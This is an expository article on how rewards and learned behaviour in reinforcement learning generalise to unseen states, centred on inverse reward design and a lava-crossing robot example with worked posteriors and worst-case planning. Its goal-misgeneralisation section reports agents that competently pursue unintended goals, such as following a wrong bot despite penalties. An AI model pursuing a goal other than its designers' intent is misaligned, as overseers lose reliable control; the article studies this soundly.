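# Training and testing environments in reinforcement learning: unseen states and how rewards generalise to them

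## What changes between training and testing

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. The designer writes the reward function, or trains a model to supply it, and hopes that an agent that collects a lot of reward will also do what the designer intended.

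Designers check an agent in the environments they train it in, and then use it somewhere else. For example, a robot trained in a simulator may be moved to a real floor, or a program that learned to choose treatments may be used for a new patient. The new environment may contain situations that the old one lacked, where neither the reward function nor the learned behaviour has been tested. Reward generalisation is the problem of how both extend to those situations. RL research was late to study new environments. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) complained that much of the field still evaluated agents on exactly the environment they had trained in, and that the resulting agents often failed on slightly altered versions of it.

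### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r, a horizon H (the number of steps the agent has), and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many authors replace the horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

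A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …), the record of one episode. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with discounting if there is any:

G(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds.

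A designer has to choose the reward function r. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes each state by a vector φ(s) of features, which are measured properties such as "this cell is grass", and gives each feature a weight. The reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features, r(s) = w·φ(s). The return of an undiscounted trajectory ξ is then w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts how often each feature occurred along the way. Designing a reward of this form means choosing w.

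### Two environments, one true reward

The training MDP is the environment or environments for which the designer wrote the reward and in which the agent learned. The testing MDP is where someone evaluates or uses the agent. Both have the same true reward, which expresses what the designer wants in every state, including states the designer never considered. The proxy reward is the function that the designer wrote or a model learned.

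The training and testing environments can differ in their states (a new type of terrain), in their dynamics (a slippery floor) or in how often each situation comes up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as a setting of free parameters that fixes the starting state and the transitions, such as one maze layout. A difference in frequency then means that training and testing use different probability distributions over levels. In Kirk and colleagues' medical example, each patient is in effect a level, because patients react differently to the same drug.

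Holding the true reward fixed excludes cases in which the designer wants something different at test time. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates task generalisation, in which only the reward changes between training and testing, from dynamics generalisation, in which only the transitions change. A car given a new destination has a new task. The kind of case that matters here is a car driving to its old destination on ice, where the transitions have changed but the designer still wants the same thing.

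Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five places where a shift can start: the initial states, the way states produce observations, the way hardware and software execute the policy, the transitions, and the reward mechanism. In their gridworld experiments with three standard algorithms, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component had changed, so a good result on new starting positions is weak evidence about performance under new dynamics. If an agent visits new states only because its policy has improved, they do not count this as a shift, because no component of the environment has changed. But nobody has checked the reward on states that the old policy never reached, whether a shift or a better policy led the agent there.

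### Three meanings of "unobserved state"

A state may never occur in training. In the standard example, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer prepares a robot for grass and dirt, but the world also contains lava. "Never occurs" has to refer to kinds of states, described by their features, because in Kirk and colleagues' formalism the identity of the level is part of the state. Every state of a new level is therefore formally new, even if the level is just another ordinary maze.

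A state may also occur so rarely that it hardly affects training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues quantify this. If the return on every level lies between 0 and 1, and the rare state matters in a fraction α of the training levels, then an agent that behaves as badly as possible on those levels and perfectly on the rest loses at most α in average return. In practice, training stops within some distance ε of the optimal return, so if α ≤ ε, this agent can count as fully trained. With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, for example, its loss is at most a tenth of the allowed shortfall.

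Longer episodes can lead an agent into states it rarely saw in training, even when the rules of the environment stay the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a gridworld where it earned +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which carried no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and was tested on 200-step episodes, in which it often destroyed them all. It then kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include monster-free stretches, removed the difference almost entirely.

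"Unobserved" can also mean that the agent cannot see some variable, even if each of its values occurs often. In this case, called partial observability, the policy receives an observation that leaves out part of the state. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies agents in worlds where gravity or friction varies between episodes but the reward function stays the same. The agent cannot observe either quantity directly and must infer it from how things move.

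Most of what follows concerns states that are absent or rare in training. Hidden variables come up again in the discussion of the Procgen games, where an agent cannot tell which level it is in.

### Why designers miss states

A designer often cannot check every possible state because there are too many. If 30 yes-or-no features describe each state, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Checking one per second would take 34 years, and each further feature would double that time. Most combinations will never arise in use, but the designer does not know which ones.

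Designers test for the situations they think of, so their tests miss the ones they overlook. In one version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' lava experiment, the designer "forgets that lava might exist". She collects samples of dirt, grass and target cells, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and assigns reward weights to its output. The classifier has no category for lava, so it must label lava as one of the other three. More samples of dirt and grass would make it more accurate on those cells but would not help it recognise lava.

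The world also changes after testing ends. New objects appear, and a driving agent meets cities and weather that its trainers had no access to. A common response is domain randomisation, in which the designer varies the simulator's friction, lighting, layout and so on widely, hoping that reality falls within the range. This often helps, but it widens training only along the dimensions the designer chose to vary, so it leaves out anything the designer forgot, such as lava.

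### Two routes and one lava cell

A robot has to reach a target by one of two routes. Route A crosses 8 cells of dirt, and route B crosses 4 cells, one of which is lava. The return of a route depends on two features, the number of steps and the number of lava cells. It equals −1 × (steps) + w × (lava cells), where w is the weight on lava. The return is therefore −8 for route A, whatever w is, and −4 + w for route B.

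| Weight on lava | Return of A | Return of B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −8 | −1 | B |
| 0 | −8 | −4 | B |
| −4 | −8 | −8 | tie |
| −10 | −8 | −14 | A |

Suppose the designer never thought of lava and left its weight at 0. The robot then takes route B. If the true weight is −10, and each step has a reward of −1, route B's total reward is 6 lower than the detour's.

If a training map has no lava, the lava count is 0 on every route, so w has no effect and the return is minus the number of steps for all four weights in the table. The designer will see the same behaviour under each weight, however long they watch the robot on that map.

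Reward functions related in this way are training-equivalent, meaning that they make the same behaviour optimal in the training MDP but may make different behaviour optimal elsewhere. This can happen even when lava appears in training. For example, if a training map has a 6-cell route through one lava cell and a 4-cell route over dirt, the lava route returns −6 + w, where w is the weight on lava, and the dirt route returns −4. The dirt route is better for every w below +2, so optimal behaviour on this map rules out the reward with a lava weight of +3 but cannot distinguish a weight of 0 from one of −10. A training state narrows down the reward only if the candidate rewards make different actions optimal there.

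### How much training leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave optimal behaviour and other kinds of evidence about the reward unaltered. Some of these changes, such as doubling every reward, affect no decision in any environment. Potential shaping is another. It picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route from the same start.

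The ambiguity about lava is harmful, and better data from the same environment will not resolve it. Skalse and colleagues prove that even the exact return of every trajectory possible from the training MDP's starting states does not constrain the rewards on transitions the agent cannot reach in that MDP. Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can help if the stretches may begin in states the agent could never reach by itself, because people can then be asked to compare stretches that involve lava.

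The same problem can arise even without new states. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for both outcomes, and another gives +10 for X and −10 for Y. The action's expected reward is 0 under both, so the two functions are training-equivalent. In the testing MDP, the floor has a different slope and the action leads to X nine times in ten. The expected reward is still 0 under the first function, but it is now 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 under the second. With rewards of ±1000, it would be 800. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transitions differ, for any chosen expected reward in the new environment, some reward function gives that value while matching the true one throughout training. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result and also concludes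 that such data are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer.

These theorems show that the training data cannot rule out every bad reward function, but they don't show that a learning algorithm will choose a bad one. That depends on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions to others, and a bias towards simple rewards would never produce the +10 and −10. The result about changed transitions also requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. The theorems do rule out any guarantee based on the training data alone, so something has to be added: an assumption, a question to the designer, a cautious way of planning, or better-chosen training levels. Inverse reward design, for instance, has the robot treat training-equivalent rewards as equally likely.

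### Wrong reward, wrong goal, incompetence

An agent may do badly in a new state because the reward is wrong there, a problem called reward misspecification. The robot that plans with a lava weight of 0 does what its reward function makes optimal. Learned rewards also fail this way. *GIFT* (2026), a work on robot learning, gives the example of a reward model trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush. The model may assign arbitrary values to states that contain molding clay, even where the two objects play the same part in the task.

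In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the agent has learned to pursue a different goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance, with positive reward for a correct sphere and negative reward for a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the new bot and kept receiving penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found that an agent in the game CoinRun ran past the coin it had been trained to reach.

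The agent may also be incompetent in the new state. When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This hurt its score less than following the wrong bot did. An idle or random agent usually scores 0 or 1 in this environment, while the agent that followed the wrong bot ended with a large negative total.

The line between a wrong goal and incompetence is not sharp. Shah and colleagues say an agent is pursuing a wrong goal only if it is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would enable it to do the task. They call this definition of capability provisional. They also do not claim that the agent contains a representation of a goal. "Pursues the wrong goal" describes behaviour that looks like a good solution to some other task.

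The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of the reward. A better world model makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

Correcting the reward function can also leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose the robot of the two routes learns a fixed policy on lava-free maps instead of planning afresh on each new map. If the lava weight is changed from 0 to −10 and training is repeated with the same random seeds, the learning algorithm receives the same rewards as before, because the training maps contain no lava. It therefore learns the same policy, and if the old policy walked into lava, the new one will too, even though the reward function is now correct.

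The distinction between a wrong reward and a wrong goal can look like a matter of labelling, and the literature draws it in more than one way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes misalignment to a specification that is either incorrect or underspecified, where underspecified means that several goals fit it on the training data but differ on new data. A lava weight of 0 could count as either, because it is wrong about lava but faultless on the training map. A workable test is to compute the written reward in the new state and compare it with what the designer wants there. If they disagree, the reward is wrong. If they agree and the agent still competently does something else, the goal is wrong. Both faults can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, because a designer can give an agent an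 imperfect reward and the agent can then generalise badly from it.

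## The lava robot: inferring the intended reward

Alice designs a reward for her robot, Rob, that trades off path length against time spent on grass. On her training map of dirt, grass and target cells, the reward produces the route she wants. Rob then starts work on a map with lava, which the reward does not penalise because Alice did not think of it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this case in 2017 to argue that a robot should treat its written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment she wrote it for, rather than taking it literally. Alice's penalty on grass is good evidence, because her training map contains grass and a different penalty could have changed the route. The map has no lava, so any other reward for lava would have produced the same route, and the zero she gave it is not evidence of what she wants.

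They compare this to the way people understand each other. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, although the sentence does not say this, because a speaker who meant all the apples would have said "all". Just as the listener considers what else the speaker could have said, Rob has to consider what other rewards Alice could have written and what each would have made Rob do on her map.

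### The reward design problem and its inverse

Alice faces the reward design problem. She has a true reward in mind, a training MDP M, a set of proxy rewards she could write down, and an idea of how the robot will behave under each. She has to pick a proxy that makes the robot's behaviour score well on the true reward, but she only considers its behaviour in M.

Earlier research on reward design assumed a competent designer and a limited agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount Singh and co-authors' observation that such an agent may do best with a reward that differs from the designer's own measure of success. In Alice's case, the designer is limited, and her proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes.

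Inverse reward design is the robot's task of inferring the true reward. The robot knows M, which proxies Alice could have written, which one she wrote, and how it would behave under each. Many true rewards could have led her to write the same proxy, so the answer is a probability distribution over possible true rewards.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a related and better-known method, infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. Inverse reward design instead starts from a designer's reward function and assumes that the behaviour it produces in training is approximately what the designer wanted.

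### A model of the designer

To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability that a designer with a given true reward would write a given proxy. Let w be the weights of a candidate true reward and v the weights of a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this probability in three steps.

They first use the maximum-entropy model of behaviour to describe how a robot with proxy v acts in M. The robot follows trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(v·φ(ξ)), so trajectories with higher proxy reward are exponentially more likely, but it sometimes takes a worse one.

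The next step is to work out how good this behaviour is under w. Let φ_v be the average feature counts of the trajectories that proxy v produces, for example 3.8 dirt cells and 0.2 grass cells. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected true return is w·φ_v.

Finally they assume that the designer tends to choose proxies whose behaviour has a high true return:

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ_v)

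The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy reward. Suppose one proxy leads to a true return of −4 and another to −6. Under the model, she is exp(2β) times as likely to choose the better proxy as the worse one, which is about 7 times for β = 1 and 55 times for β = 2. With β = 0 she picks at random, so her choice carries no information about the reward she intended. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best available proxy approaches 1.

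Bayes' rule turns the model around. With P(w) as the prior, the probability the robot gives to w before it sees the proxy, the posterior is

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ_v) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ_u) over every proxy u that Alice could have written, or an integral if the proxies form a continuum. The proxy v enters the posterior only through φ_v. If two proxies produce the same behaviour on the training map, Rob draws the same conclusions from both, whatever weights Alice gave to terrain that the map lacks.

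### Why the normalising constant matters

Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies add up to 1 for a given w. It is easy to confuse with the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1, which is a sum over candidate true rewards. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confused the two at first and called the sum over proxies "a very strange statement". When the robot compares two candidates, it can ignore the posterior's constant, which is the same for both, but it must keep Z(w), which generally differs between them.

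Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, give an example of what happens without it when a robot learns from a demonstration instead of a written reward. A person shows a robot arm how to hold a cup at an angle s between 0 (horizontal) and π/2 (vertical), and the robot has to decide between two rewards. One favours a horizontal cup and equals −5(s + 1), which falls from −5 to about −12.9 as s increases. The other favours a vertical cup and equals −(π/2 − s), which rises from about −1.6 to 0.

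Suppose the person holds the cup perfectly horizontally and β is 1. A robot that leaves out the normalising constant compares exp(−5) with exp(−1.57) and gives the horizontal reward a probability of 3%. The robot gets this wrong because the vertical reward is higher at every angle, including horizontal. If the robot divides each exponential by the total for the same reward over all the angles the person could have shown, the probability of the horizontal reward rises to 95%. A demonstration supports a reward if it scores well under that reward compared with the other demonstrations the person could have given.

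The same holds for Alice's proxy. A candidate gains no posterior probability by giving a high return to every route on the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which adding the same vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and each term of Z(w) by the same factor, exp(β w·φ₀).

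Computing Z(w) takes a lot of computation. Each term contains φ_u, and to find φ_u the robot must work out how it would behave in the training MDP with proxy u. It therefore has to solve a complete planning problem for every proxy Alice could have written. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable, because the usual methods for estimating a posterior avoid computing the normalising constant over candidate rewards but still require Z(w).

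### Two approximations

One way out is to sample. The robot draws N proxies at random, solves the training MDP for each, and replaces the full sum with

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + exp(β w·φ₁) + … + exp(β w·φ_N)

Here φ₁ to φ_N are the feature counts for the sampled proxies, and φ_w are the counts when the robot optimises the candidate w. The robot can reuse the N sampled plans for every candidate and needs only one extra plan per candidate for the first term.

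Some printings of this formula have w·φ_w as the first term, without the exponential, or exp(w·φ_w), without the β. Both look like misprints, because the term stands for one more proxy in the sum and so must have the same form as the others. Without the exponential, the term could also be negative, such as −4, while the others are all positive.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included the first term because they found that it helped. A likely reason is that the behaviour that optimises w supplies the largest term of the sum, and a random sample can easily miss it. If it does, Ẑ(w) will be too small and w will look too probable. Similarly, Hoegerman and Losey prove for demonstrations that, as β grows, the largest term dominates the constant and a robot that uses only this term does at least as well as one that averages over a finite random sample.

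The other approximation compares Alice's behaviour with every trajectory the training MDP allows, instead of with the behaviour of other proxies:

Z(w) = (sum over all ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

This is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, in which a demonstrator with true reward w produces trajectory ξ with probability exp(w·φ(ξ)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all trajectories. The probability of β independent demonstrations is the product of β such fractions. If the demonstrations have average feature counts φ_v, the numerators multiply to exp(β w·φ_v) and the denominators multiply to the expression above.

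The robot can therefore solve the training MDP with Alice's proxy, record the average feature counts, and run ordinary IRL as if Alice had given it β demonstrations with those counts. The better the robot assumes Alice is at reward design, the larger β is. The result is approximate because this sum includes trajectories that no available proxy would produce, which the original one leaves out. Both methods still need explicit planning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as a bottleneck for larger environments.

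### Three possible weights for lava

A small example shows what the posterior contains. Alice's training map has two routes to the target, a detour of 4 dirt cells and a shortcut of 2 grass cells. Her true reward is −1 per step and a further −2 per grass cell, so the detour returns −4 and the shortcut −6. For simplicity, Rob always takes the best route under its proxy, β is 1, and Alice could have written only two proxies, one that leads to the detour and one that leads to the shortcut. She writes the one that leads to the detour.

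Rob considers three weights for lava, −10, 0 and +10, and gives each a prior probability of one third. No route on the training map crosses lava, so each route has the same return under all three weights. The numerator of the likelihood is therefore always exp(−4), or about 0.0183, and the normalising constant is always exp(−4) + exp(−6), or about 0.0208, which gives each weight a likelihood of 0.88. When Rob multiplies each likelihood by one third and divides by the sum of the three products, each posterior probability is again one third.

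Alice's choice of proxy gives Rob fairly strong evidence about grass, although it gives none about lava. Rob might initially consider weights of −2 and 0 for grass equally likely. If the true weight were 0, the shortcut would return −2 and the detour −4, and Alice would have chosen the proxy for the detour with a probability of only 0.12. The probability of −2 therefore rises from 50% to 88%.

The same thing happens with features that always occur together. If two sensors recognise the target and never disagree in training, Rob can infer at most the sum of their weights from Alice's proxy. The weight could belong entirely to either sensor or be split evenly between them, and Rob cannot tell which until it meets a cell where the sensors disagree.

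Reading the proxy does not change Rob's beliefs about lava. If its prior had given 98% to a weight of 0, its posterior would too. The reviewer who had trouble with Z(w) also asked what to do about the prior, which is all Rob has to go on for unseen terrain. Inverse reward design stops Rob from treating Alice's zero as information about lava, but it gives Rob no reason to think that lava is dangerous. The average of −10, 0 and +10 is 0, so a robot that plans for the average reward will treat lava as ordinary ground, just as Alice's proxy does. To avoid lava, Rob has to plan for the worst plausible weight.

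### The true reward must be among the candidates

Bayes' rule only moves probability between the candidate rewards that the prior includes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are linear in the features, and they note that if Rob's features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no linear reward would represent what Alice wants.

Suppose the target is pure yellow, the grass pure green and the lava pure red. In RGB values, yellow (1, 1, 0) is the sum of red (1, 0, 0) and green (0, 1, 0), so any reward that is a weighted sum of the three values gives yellow the reward of red plus the reward of green. If the target has a reward of +1 and grass −0.2, lava must have +1.2. The candidates that fit Alice's wishes about the target and grass all make lava more attractive than the target, so being cautious doesn't help the robot.

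The definition of inverse reward design does not require linear rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the robot has a prior over true rewards and can feasibly approximate the posterior. A richer set of candidate rewards is more likely to include the true reward. But it also includes more training-equivalent rewards, so the robot is more uncertain and has to do more computation.

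### The designer's errors must be independent noise

In the designer model, Alice's mistakes are random, and a mistake becomes exponentially less likely the more it lowers the intended reward earned in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a relatively simple error model and leave systematic, biased errors to future work.

The assumption matters more when a designer writes several rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, which is easier than finding a single proxy that works in all of them. It assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward, so the robot can multiply their likelihoods.

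Suppose Alice writes rewards for five maps like the one above, and in each she types a grass penalty of 0.2 instead of 2 because she has misremembered the units. All five rewards send Rob over the grass. Each one favours a true grass weight of 0 over the correct −2 by a factor of about 7. If Rob treats the five mistakes as independent, it multiplies these factors, and its odds for the wrong weight over the right one increase about 22,000-fold. But the mistakes have a single cause, so together they should count as little more evidence than one.

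*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the whole set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This avoids modelling how designers err, but somebody still has to justify the assumed correlation.

### The robot must know the training environment

Rob can interpret Alice's proxy only in combination with her map. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. For example, if each weight Alice wrote were the true weight plus a random error that didn't depend on the map, her zero for lava would be as informative as her number for grass.

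If the proxy does depend on the map, a robot with the wrong map can draw badly wrong conclusions. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are mistaken about which options a person had. Some types of mistake do much more damage than others. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

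Something similar can happen to Rob. Suppose its records wrongly list a training map with a 4-cell dirt route and a 2-cell shortcut that includes one lava cell. Rob simulates Alice's proxy on this map. The proxy gives lava a weight of 0, so the simulated robot takes the shortcut, and Rob infers that Alice was content to see it cross lava. The shortcut returns −12, −2 or +8 under the three candidate weights, compared with −4 for the dirt route. The probability Rob assigns to the correct weight, −10, falls from one third to about 0.02%.

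If Alice really had seen this map, she would have noticed the lava and written a reward that kept Rob on the dirt. The same calculation would then have given the correct weight a probability of 89%.

| Lava weight | Training map without lava | Lava map listed by mistake | Lava map that Alice designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 33% | 0.02% | 89% |
| 0 | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| +10 | 33% | 53% | under 0.001% |

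The conclusion therefore depends as much on the environment as on the reward, so developers who use this method have to record which environments the designer looked at. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses the same designer model, but the system itself proposes new training environments to the designer and adds them to the set, which produces this record automatically.

### When the designer is wrong about the robot

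A robot with a perfect record of the training environment can still infer the wrong reward if the designer misunderstood that environment or what the robot can do in it. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) attribute reward misspecification to these misunderstandings and to people's limited ability to predict how a robot will act on a reward.

In their framework, a person starts with expectations about behaviour. Each expectation limits how often the robot may visit some set of states. For example, "never enter the puddle" sets that frequency to zero. The person then looks for a reward function that would lead to the expected behaviour in the environment as they picture it. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward "human-sufficient" if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations. They call such a reward misspecified if at least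 one optimal policy in the robot's actual environment breaks an expectation.

In their main example, one switch takes the robot to a safe end state and another takes it to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed them up. A reward that looks correct to the supervisor would therefore send the robot to the unsafe state. They use this example to prove that sometimes no reward function is both human-sufficient and correct in the robot's environment. They conclude that this rules out inverse reward design, because that method searches for one true reward that holds in both the intended and the actual environment.

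That conclusion is too strong. In their notation, a reward depends on a state and the action taken there. The robot cannot act after reaching an end state, so only its choice of switch can earn a reward, and the supervisor's confusion about the switches inevitably ends up in the reward function. If the reward can depend on the state the robot reaches, as it does for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, then +1 for the safe state and −1 for the unsafe one is correct in both environments.

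With inverse reward design, the robot may still fail to infer this reward. Suppose β is 1 and the robot gives equal prior probability to the correct reward and to its reverse, which gives +1 for the unsafe state. The robot simulates the supervisor's proxy in the real environment, reaches the unsafe state in the simulation, and gives the reversed reward a probability of 88%. If it instead simulated the proxy in the environment as the supervisor pictures it, with the switches swapped, it would give the correct reward a probability of 88%.

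The M in the designer model should therefore be the environment that the designer had in mind when she judged the behaviour. Alice watched Rob on the training map, so for her M is the training map. If someone writes a reward and never runs it, M may exist only in their head, and the robot would have to learn it separately. The algorithm that Mechergui and Sreedharan propose also needs this information, since it assumes access to the person's beliefs about the environment.

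They tested the algorithm in five types of gridworld, from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12 cells, where the simulated person had a slightly wrong map. In one type, the robot could use a moving walkway that the person did not know about. The algorithm asks the person about doubtful states and never returns a policy that breaks an expectation. A baseline that they label inverse reward design broke an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations, depending on the gridworld and its size.

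But instead of computing a posterior over rewards, this baseline gives a high reward to every state that all optimal policies visit on the person's map and a negative reward to every state that none of them visits. A posterior would leave open whether the person wanted the robot to avoid an unvisited state or the state was merely out of the way. The experiment therefore does not show how well the full method copes with a designer's false beliefs.

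## The lava robot: planning when a reward is unknown

After reading Alice's proxy, Rob still assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. It must choose between the earlier example's dirt detour A, which returns −8, and lava route B, which returns −4 plus the lava weight.

### Average and worst case

| Lava weight | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | −14 |
| 0 | −8 | −4 |
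| +10 | −8 | +6 |
| Average | −8 | −4 |
| Worst case | −8 | −14 |

If Rob maximises its average return, it takes route B and crosses the lava. If it maximises its worst-case return, it takes route A.

Averaging over the candidate weights discards the uncertainty, because the return is linear in the lava weight and only the mean affects Rob's choice. Rob would choose the same way whether the candidates were −1, 0 and +1, all equally likely, or it was certain that lava was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case.

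The average does respond to large dangers. If the lowest candidate were −100, the average weight would be −30 and both kinds of robot would take the detour. In the example, the averaging robot crosses the lava because the possible harm and the possible benefit are the same size. If the posterior is right, crossing is the better choice, with an average return of −4 instead of −8. The case for caution is that the posterior may be wrong. For unseen terrain it only repeats the prior, and nobody has shown that unfamiliar terrain is as likely to help a robot as to harm it.

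*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), by contrast, recommends averaging over the possible rewards when robots have to extend an expert's behaviour to new environments, as a balance between optimism and conservatism. It replaces a biased uniform prior over rewards with one that limits how large the resulting values can be.

Worst-case planning also lowers Rob's return when the new terrain is good. If lava is worth +10, Rob gets −8 instead of +6, a loss of 14. If lava is harmless, Rob loses 4. The detour is better only if the weight is −10, and then it raises the return by 6.

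### One minimum or one per step

With many features, Rob cannot list every plausible reward, so it draws N weight vectors w₁ to w_N from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare two ways to do this. One takes a single minimum over the whole trajectory:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The other takes a new minimum at every time step t:

maximise over ξ: Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

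The per-step rule is always at least as pessimistic as the whole-trajectory rule, because it can combine the worst parts of several samples. Suppose the map also has ice, and a 4-step shortcut crosses one cell of lava and one of ice. Rob has drawn three samples, with lava and ice weights of (−10, +10), (+10, −10) and (0, 0). The two weights cancel in every sample, so the shortcut's worst-case return over the whole trajectory is −4, and Rob prefers it to the 8-step detour, which returns −8. Under the per-step rule, lava and ice each count as −10, so the shortcut's return is −24 and Rob takes the detour. If both terrains really are that bad, the detour's return is 16 higher than the shortcut's.

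In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step rule substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the number of samples is small. The per-step rule keeps Rob safe if one sample has a bad weight for lava and another has a bad weight for ice, whereas the single minimum needs one sample with both. If Rob draws five samples, and each weight is independently −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, the chance of drawing the −10 weights he needs is 75% with the per-step rule and 45% with the single minimum. With four new terrains instead of two, the chances are 57% and 6%.

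The per-step rule is also easier to plan with because it gives each state a single reward, so Rob can use an ordinary MDP planner. The trajectory-wide minimum does not split into rewards for individual states. However, the per-step rule ignores links between weights, so Rob would treat both lava and ice as dangerous even if it knew that exactly one of them was.

Under either rule, drawing more samples makes Rob more cautious, even though they only approximate the same posterior more closely. If the posterior for the lava weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the lowest of 10 samples is about −15 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is about −32.

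### Worst cases need a reference point

Adding the same constant to the return of every route does not change which route is best under a given reward. In worst-case planning, though, each candidate reward can have a different constant added, and this can change which route Rob chooses.

If Rob considers only two candidate rewards, with lava weights of −10 and 0, route A returns −8 under both, while route B returns −14 under the first and −4 under the second. Rob takes route A because its worst case is better. If the second candidate also gives −20 for the start cell, which is on both routes, its returns become −28 for A and −24 for B. Route B is still 4 points better under this candidate, but these returns are now the worst cases for both routes, so Rob takes route B and crosses the lava.

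To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure each candidate's rewards from a reference point. They tried the initial state, the feature counts from training, and the log of a normalising constant.

Using the initial state as the reference means shifting the features so that they are all 0 in the start cell. Staying there then earns 0 under every candidate reward, so Rob tends to stay when the candidates disagree strongly about everything else. If the reference is instead the training feature counts, it represents the average behaviour that Alice's proxy reward produced on her map, and Rob falls back on routes that resemble that behaviour.

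The log normaliser is computed separately for each candidate:

cᵢ = log(sum over all ξ of exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)))

The difference wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ is the log-probability that a maximum-entropy robot with reward wᵢ would follow ξ. A trajectory scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate reward.

Rob's route in the lava example depends on the choice of reference. If Rob starts on dirt and its training route was all dirt, both the initial state and the training counts make dirt the zero point. Lava is then 10 below zero in the worst case, and Rob takes route A. With the log normaliser, each route's score is close to its shortfall from the best route under the same candidate reward. In the worst case, route A falls 14 short, if lava is worth +10, and route B falls 6 short, if lava is worth −10. Rob therefore takes route B across the lava, because missing a bonus now counts as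 much as suffering a penalty.

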